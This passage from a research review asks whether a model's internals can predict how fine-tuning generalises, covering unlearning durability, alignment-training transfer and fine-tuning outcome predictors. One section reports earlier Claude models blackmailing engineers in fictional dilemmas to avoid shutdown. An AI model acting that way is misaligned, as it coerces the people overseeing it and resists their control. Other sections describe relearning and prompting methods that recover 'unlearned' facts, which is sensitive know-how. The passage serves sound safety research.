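| Probe on the last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Gain from relearning other forgotten facts | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

After RMU, a linear probe could no longer detect the facts, but relearning half of them brought back many of the others. A fact can therefore be easy to recover even when a linear probe can't detect it. The relearning result for NPO is weaker because, with 48 people, a value of 0.6 is less than two standard errors from chance, although all the runs went in the same direction.

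The test in the last row needs no access to the model's internals. Every unlearned model gave the correct city a far lower probability than a model never trained on the person did, and merely lacking the fact would not push the probability that low. A developer could use this gap to detect unlearning. The gap doesn't prove that the fact survives, because training could in principle erase a fact and also lower the probability of the correct answer.

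Disagreement about unlearning is partly over definitions. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it out without changing the weights, and as erased otherwise. It therefore classes NPO and RMU as erasure, though it acknowledges that light fine-tuning can restore some of what they remove. Forecasting durability requires a stricter standard that also considers whether fine-tuning can restore the knowledge, because the model may be trained further.

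Current methods do badly by that standard. In 2024, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the removed facts. Accuracy on other removed facts, which the models couldn't have inferred from the first set, recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) notes that teaching a model to answer "I don't know" adds a new behaviour that ordinary fine-tuning can undo. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that changed questions and strategic prompts can recover information from models that pass standard tests. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes filtering the pretraining data instead, so that the model doesn't learn the dangerous material.

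Internals can partly predict which unlearned knowledge will return. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a model's activations for a question with the names removed from its activations for the original question, for example one about Harry Potter. These differences tend to point the same way when a model has knowledge of the subject and scatter when it doesn't. Across about 45 unlearned models, those with more scattered differences tended to recover less knowledge when given examples in the prompt. The rank correlation was −0.51, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation in rank. The direction of the relationship changed with the method of recovery, so the measurement doesn't give a general score for durability.

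### When alignment training carries over

A behaviour also has to hold in situations the training didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The personal blog ice-ice-bear (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the blackmail to the pretrained model rather than to faulty rewards, which would make it another case of post-training failing to override pretraining.

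Training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced their own misbehaviour on one test of such dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, also helped. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, an unsigned summary, training on example responses that included ethical reasoning cut blackmail from 22% to 3%, while training on the same responses without the reasoning cut it only to 15%. The summary also reports that 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens imitating the test.

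Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues saw both results in the same models, depending on what the training examples taught.

No one has yet shown that a model's internals can predict which of the two will happen. Lindsey gives anticipating how training will shape alignment as one reason for the team's work. Existing measurements might even lead to the wrong prediction. By Li and colleagues' measure of distance between prompts, training on cases that imitate the blackmail test should transfer to it better than training on advice about other people's dilemmas, yet the advice needed far fewer tokens.

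A better forecast might compare the reasons behind the model's answers rather than the situations it responds to. Before training, a researcher could check whether the advice examples and the blackmail test activate the same features for honesty or respect for oversight, and whether the imitation cases mostly activate features for the test's fictional setting. The researcher would then rank several datasets by this overlap, train a separate copy of the model on each, and compare the ranking with the results of audits that don't resemble any of the datasets.

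## Whether internals forecast better than simpler measurements

Most forecasts so far predict different things, such as the spread of misalignment or the return of forgotten facts, so their accuracy is hard to compare. Forecasts of a fine-tuned model's test score are easier to compare, because researchers have tried to predict that score from probes, output probabilities, dataset statistics and short trial runs.

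### Three probes against random numbers

*Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022) describes an early attempt to predict scores from model internals. It covers 25 models of BERT's generation: five pretrained ones and 20 copies that the researchers had damaged by training them on scrambled Wikipedia text. In each of a model's 12 layers, probes tried to detect seven properties of a sentence, such as its tense. A linear formula then predicted the model's fine-tuned score from three of the 84 probe accuracies:

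score ≈ b₀ + b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + b₃a₃

With only 25 models, such a formula can fit fairly well even if its inputs are uninformative. The error will also be small on any task where all the models score about the same. The researchers therefore fitted the same kind of formula using random numbers as inputs, and reported how much smaller the error was with the probes. For example, if random numbers give an error of 5 points and the probes give 2, the reduction is 60%. Across six language tasks, the reduction ranged from 42% to 81%.

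These figures are probably too favourable. For each task, the researchers tried all 95,284 sets of three probes and reported the best. A fair control would search through as many sets of random numbers. The damaged copies also make the task easier, since a probe may only need to detect the damage. And beating random numbers doesn't show that probes beat a simple measurement such as perplexity.

### When perplexity picks the wrong model

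Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested whether developers can find the base model that will fine-tune best by choosing the one with the lowest perplexity. They fine-tuned 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model, which differed in their training objective or data. They then checked how often perplexity and other measurements correctly predicted the better model in a pair, across all 1,225 pairs.

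| Measurement before fine-tuning | Commonsense reasoning | Questions with documents supplied | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on gaps in a text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score with solved examples in the prompt, documents supplied | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Score with solved examples in the prompt, from memory | 44% | 45% | 47% |
| Classifier combining five measurements | 75% | 73% | 75% |

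Choosing the model with lower perplexity was wrong in 62% to 67% of pairs, which is worse than chance. Choosing the model with higher perplexity would have been right in those same pairs, so perplexity was still informative. But the reversal probably comes from this particular set of models. Some variants had learned to fill gaps in a text instead of always predicting the next token, which can raise ordinary perplexity and still help with fine-tuning. In another set of models, choosing the one with lower perplexity might work better.

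The model's score on questions answered from memory was also a poor predictor, even of its score on the same kind of question after fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues tested the classifier on variants it hadn't seen, and it did best overall. It still picked the wrong model about a quarter of the time, mostly when the two models ended up with similar scores.

Output probabilities may predict better if the text resembles what post-training will reward. In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a strong model write an answer that met every item on a checklist, then a flawed answer of similar length that failed one to five items. They measured how often a base model gave the good answer a higher probability. Across 16 base models, this rate had correlations above 0.9 with the instruction-tuned versions' performance on open-ended tasks.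 Accuracy on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, correlated only weakly with later performance.

The method needs no activations and no training, but its accuracy is hard to judge because the models ranged from 4 billion to a trillion parameters and each company had post-trained its own. Zeng and colleagues, by contrast, kept the size fixed and fine-tuned every variant themselves. Qwen2.5-7B also chose the good medical answer only 40.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the score must partly measure something else, perhaps how well a base model handles the test format. Li and colleagues then gave three base models the same reinforcement learning, and the models finished in the predicted order, which would happen by chance one time in six.

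### A hundred steps of training

Luo and colleagues predict the score of a particular fine-tuning run, not which base model is best. Their method, TuneAhead, combines measurements of the dataset with a 100-step trial. The table shows the root-mean-square error of predicted MMLU scores for fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first row is derived from the share of variance that the other methods explained.

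| Basis of the prediction | Typical error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the average score | about 17 |
| Extending the trial's loss curve in a straight line | 7.43 |
| Starting model's perplexity on the dataset | 6.58 |
| TuneAhead, dataset measurements only | 3.50 |
| TuneAhead, trial measurements only | 3.38 |
| How fast the loss falls during the trial | 3.33 |
| Scores of smaller models | 2.11 |
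| TuneAhead, all measurements | 1.47 |

How fast the loss fell predicted the score as well as all ten trial measurements did. Combining the trial with the dataset measurements more than halved the error, so each contains information the other lacks. The four most important inputs were measurements of the loss or the dataset, not of features or circuits. The top two were how stable the loss was during the trial and how little it changed when the researchers perturbed the weights, followed by the shares of unusual and near-duplicate examples in the dataset.

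Part of this accuracy comes from how widely the scores varied. Only 44% of the test runs ended above 50% on MMLU, and one run Luo and colleagues examined scored 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Detecting a run that badly damages the model is easier than choosing between two good datasets. The predictor also doesn't transfer unchanged to other models. Luo and colleagues trained new predictors on 400 runs of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 450 of Qwen2-0.5B, and their errors were higher, at 5.02 and 3.75 points.

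### What no measurement before training can predict

Two runs with the same model, data and settings can end with different scores, because training uses the examples in a random order. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* divides the expected squared error of the best possible forecast, after c steps of a trial, into two parts:

error(c) = floor + V(c)

The floor is the error that would remain after observing the whole run, and V(c) is the uncertainty that a longer trial could remove. Under the paper's assumptions, V(c) eventually shrinks no faster than K·c^(−α), where K and α depend on the task and the training method. If V(c) follows this curve and α is 1, doubling the trial length halves V(c). If α is 0.25, halving V(c) takes a trial 16 times as long.

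Before training, c is zero, and runs that differ only in their random order must get the same forecast. The variation between these runs therefore sets a minimum error for every method, including those based on features or circuits. Luo and colleagues reduced this variation by averaging each score over three runs.

To measure how quickly a trial removes uncertainty, the researchers trained 1,500 times at each trial length. Very short trials were enough for SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, but the outcome stayed uncertain for much longer on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. Even long trials helped little on tasks with noisy labels, which the paper attributes to a high floor. But by the paper's definition the floor should be low, because anyone who had observed the whole run would know the final weights, leaving only noise in the test itself. Some of the measured floor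 may therefore be uncertainty that even longer trials would remove.

### Prompt examples as a stand-in for training

Putting training examples in a model's prompt gives a rough preview of fine-tuning without changing any weights. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, use this to predict which other subjects a fine-tuning run will affect:

1. They run the model on training questions with and without two worked solutions in the prompt, and select the 100 SAE features that change most.
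2. They add worked examples from another subject, such as law, and measure how much the same 100 features change.
3. They predict a larger change in test scores for subjects where these features change more.

After Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on LIMO's mathematics solutions, 57 of the 100 selected features were among the 100 that changed most. The SAE had 28,672 features, so a random selection of 100 would on average include fewer than one of these. Across subjects, the predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the size of the change in test scores in all three models tested. Predictions from a probe on the raw activations had no meaningful correlation with these changes.

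The correlations overstate how well a developer could predict the changes, because Zhang and colleagues tested the subjects whose scores had changed most and least. Selecting these extremes makes a strong correlation more likely, and nobody could select them without first seeing the results. The method also predicts only the size of a change, not its direction. Nearly all the scores fell, and Qwen's fell most in engineering, chemistry and physics. Someone who knew only that the training data was mathematical might have guessed that subjects involving calculation would change most.

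For reinforcement learning, the predictions correlated only weakly with the results. The correlation became strong when Zhang and colleagues used the features that training had actually changed, so the weak step was predicting from the prompt which features would change.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with this stand-in. Gröger, Wen and Brbić compared the activations of 18 models before and after training with low-rank adapters on 17 tasks. On average, 83% of the change in activations, measured by squared length, was the same for every input. Training only a constant vector for each layer gave an average accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for the adapters and 62.0% for the starting models.

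Examples in the prompt changed the activations in a way that varied more with the input than the adapters' change did, and the parts of the two changes common to all inputs were nearly orthogonal. This is consistent with the overlap that Zhang and colleagues found, because they squared each feature's change, which removed its sign. A prompt may therefore help identify which features fine-tuning will affect without showing whether it will strengthen or weaken them.

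### Predicting which neurons will matter

*Predicting Fine-Tuning Recruitment from Base-Model Gate Geometry* (Konrad, 2026) also uses the starting model to predict changes in neurons. It studies layers in which each neuron has a gate that controls its output. Fine-tuning can reuse a neuron that is already active, or switch on one that is almost silent but close to its gate's threshold. Measuring activity alone misses the almost silent neurons, so Konrad's score also includes how sharply the gate responds to small changes in its input, and multiplies the result by the size of the gradient.

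In Gemma-2-2B-it, 398 of the 9,216 neurons in one layer were important after fine-tuning on at least one of several tasks. Konrad's 50 highest-scoring neurons included 41 of these, compared with 36 for the best score based on activity and 28 for activity alone. Fifty neurons chosen at random would include about two. In a small Qwen model, the corresponding numbers were 25, 18 and 14. Konrad's score therefore uses internals to forecast which neurons training will use, but it doesn't forecast what the model will do with them.

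Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, compare predictions made before and after a tiny trial run. The trial uses 1% of the data and 1% of the normal learning rate. Their method takes the resulting weight change Δθ, multiplies it by a factor K to approximate a full run, and estimates each neuron's importance there:

importance after training ≈ importance now + ½[S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

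S describes how sensitive a neuron's importance is to changes in the weights. The result is averaged over ten values of K, and only the 20% of neurons with the highest estimates are trained. The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy after this training.

| How they chose the neurons | Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 88.3% | 43.8% |
| Importance in the starting model | 87.5% | 55.8% |
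| Importance after the trial | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| Importance extrapolated from the trial | 98.5% | 98.8% |

Inspecting the starting model was no better than random choice for logic and only moderately better for arithmetic. The trial produced most of the gain in arithmetic, and extrapolation added more, especially on harder problems. The comparison is indirect because it measures the trained model's performance, not whether the method chose the right neurons. The tasks also have very short answers, so the result may not apply to ordinary assistant training.

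Konrad's method uses the gradient, which gives the direction of the first training step and so already provides some of the information a trial would. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses the same idea to forecast how narrow fine-tuning will shift a model towards or away from misalignment. For insecure code, estimates from the starting weights correlated with the actual shifts at about 0.79, after averaging over groups of test items. The correlation was as strong after 20 steps as after 375, so a very short trial might have worked equally well.

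### A model trained to predict its own generalisation

Researchers can also train a model to make the forecast. In one experiment, they gave Qwen3-4B-Base a prompt containing examples of bad advice in one area, such as careers, followed by a question from another, such as investing. They trained it to give the answer that a copy fine-tuned on those examples had given.

The training covered 50 areas of advice and left out another 50 for testing. On the new areas, the trained model was better than an untrained model given the same prompts at predicting how harmful the fine-tuned copies' answers would be. It also beat a simple baseline that reused results from other fine-tuned copies, but a model with 0.5 billion parameters did not beat that baseline.

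The training was necessary because examples in a prompt don't reliably produce the same generalisation as fine-tuning. But the forecast results were not very surprising, since a person who knew about emergent misalignment could also have guessed that training a model on bad career advice leads it to give bad financial advice. The researchers tried to test the method on stranger cases but couldn't reproduce them in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

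### The trial run as the baseline to beat

| Method | Inputs | Cost | What it predicts | Accuracy | New models or tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* | Accuracy of three probes | Small probes, plus past fine-tuning scores | Fine-tuned score | Error 42–81% below random numbers | Cross-validated on 25 models; new probes for each task |
| Zeng and colleagues | Perplexity and scores with prompt examples | Testing each model, plus past fine-tuning scores | Better model of a pair | Wrong on 25–27% of pairs | 71–73% right on a task not used to fit it |
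| Li and colleagues | Preference between two answers | Writing and scoring answer pairs | Ranking of base models | Correlation above 0.9 | Correct order for three models after reinforcement learning |
| Luo and colleagues | Dataset statistics and a 100-step trial | About 5% of a full run, plus hundreds of past runs | Fine-tuned score | Error of 1.47 points | Needs refitting; errors of 3.75 and 5.02 points |
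| Zhang and colleagues | SAE features with prompt examples | An SAE and a few prompts | Size of change in other subjects | Correlation above 0.7 on selected subjects | Three models; weak for reinforcement learning |
| Konrad | Neuron activity, gates and gradients | A small set of examples | Neurons that training will use | 41 of 50 | 25 of 50 in a second model |
| Chen and colleagues | Neuron importance and a tiny trial | 1% of the data, plus the importance calculation | Neurons worth training | 98.8% in arithmetic after training | Also tested on two larger models |
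| Self-prediction | Training examples as text | Many fine-tuned copies | Harmfulness of answers in other areas | Better than simple baselines at 4B | Works on new areas; fails at 0.5B |

The accuracy figures aren't on the same scale, so they can't show which method is most accurate overall. For example, the SAE method predicts which subjects will change, unlike TuneAhead. To find out whether internals improve forecasts, researchers would have to forecast the same runs with and without internals, and check whether including them brings the error below that of a forecast based on a trial run.

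A short training trial is hard to outperform as a forecast because it reflects everything that affects the outcome, including the learning rate and the adapter's rank, which strongly affected subliminal learning. Measuring extractability, one of the more successful internal predictors, itself requires some training. Luo and colleagues' figures imply that a trial takes only about 5% of the computation of a full run, and that a developer who continued only the runs with predicted scores above 55% would save 58% of the computation and keep 94.5% of the successful runs.

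### Where internals may still help

A trial run can reveal only the behaviours that someone tests for. The forecasts from the Dolci preference data didn't require anyone to name a behaviour first, and predicting an MMLU score would not have revealed the pond stories. The forecasts' R² of 0.9 applies to changes in groups of features and can't be compared with TuneAhead's errors.

Tests can also miss behaviours that appear only in rare contexts. If a behaviour appears on one prompt in 10,000, a test of 300 prompts has only about a 3% chance of including one. Searching the training data for unusual combinations of features could reveal the context before any test does, although the Dolci forecasts were less accurate for small groups of prompts. Internals can also make a trial more informative. For instance, the toxic persona feature rose before the ordinary misalignment score.

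Internals might also explain why a run fails. In the run that scored 20.2%, TuneAhead identified an unstable loss and many duplicate examples. Luo and colleagues lowered the learning rate, adjusted the optimiser, and removed duplicates and outliers, and the score rose to 48.7%. Because they made these changes together, we can't tell which problem mattered most. The diagnosis also doesn't show whether the failed model had lost its knowledge or had merely stopped expressing it. A probe could help distinguish these cases by testing whether the correct answers are still present in the model's activations. If they are, a few examples of the right answer format might repair the model. If they aren't, the developer would probably do better to return to the starting checkpoint.
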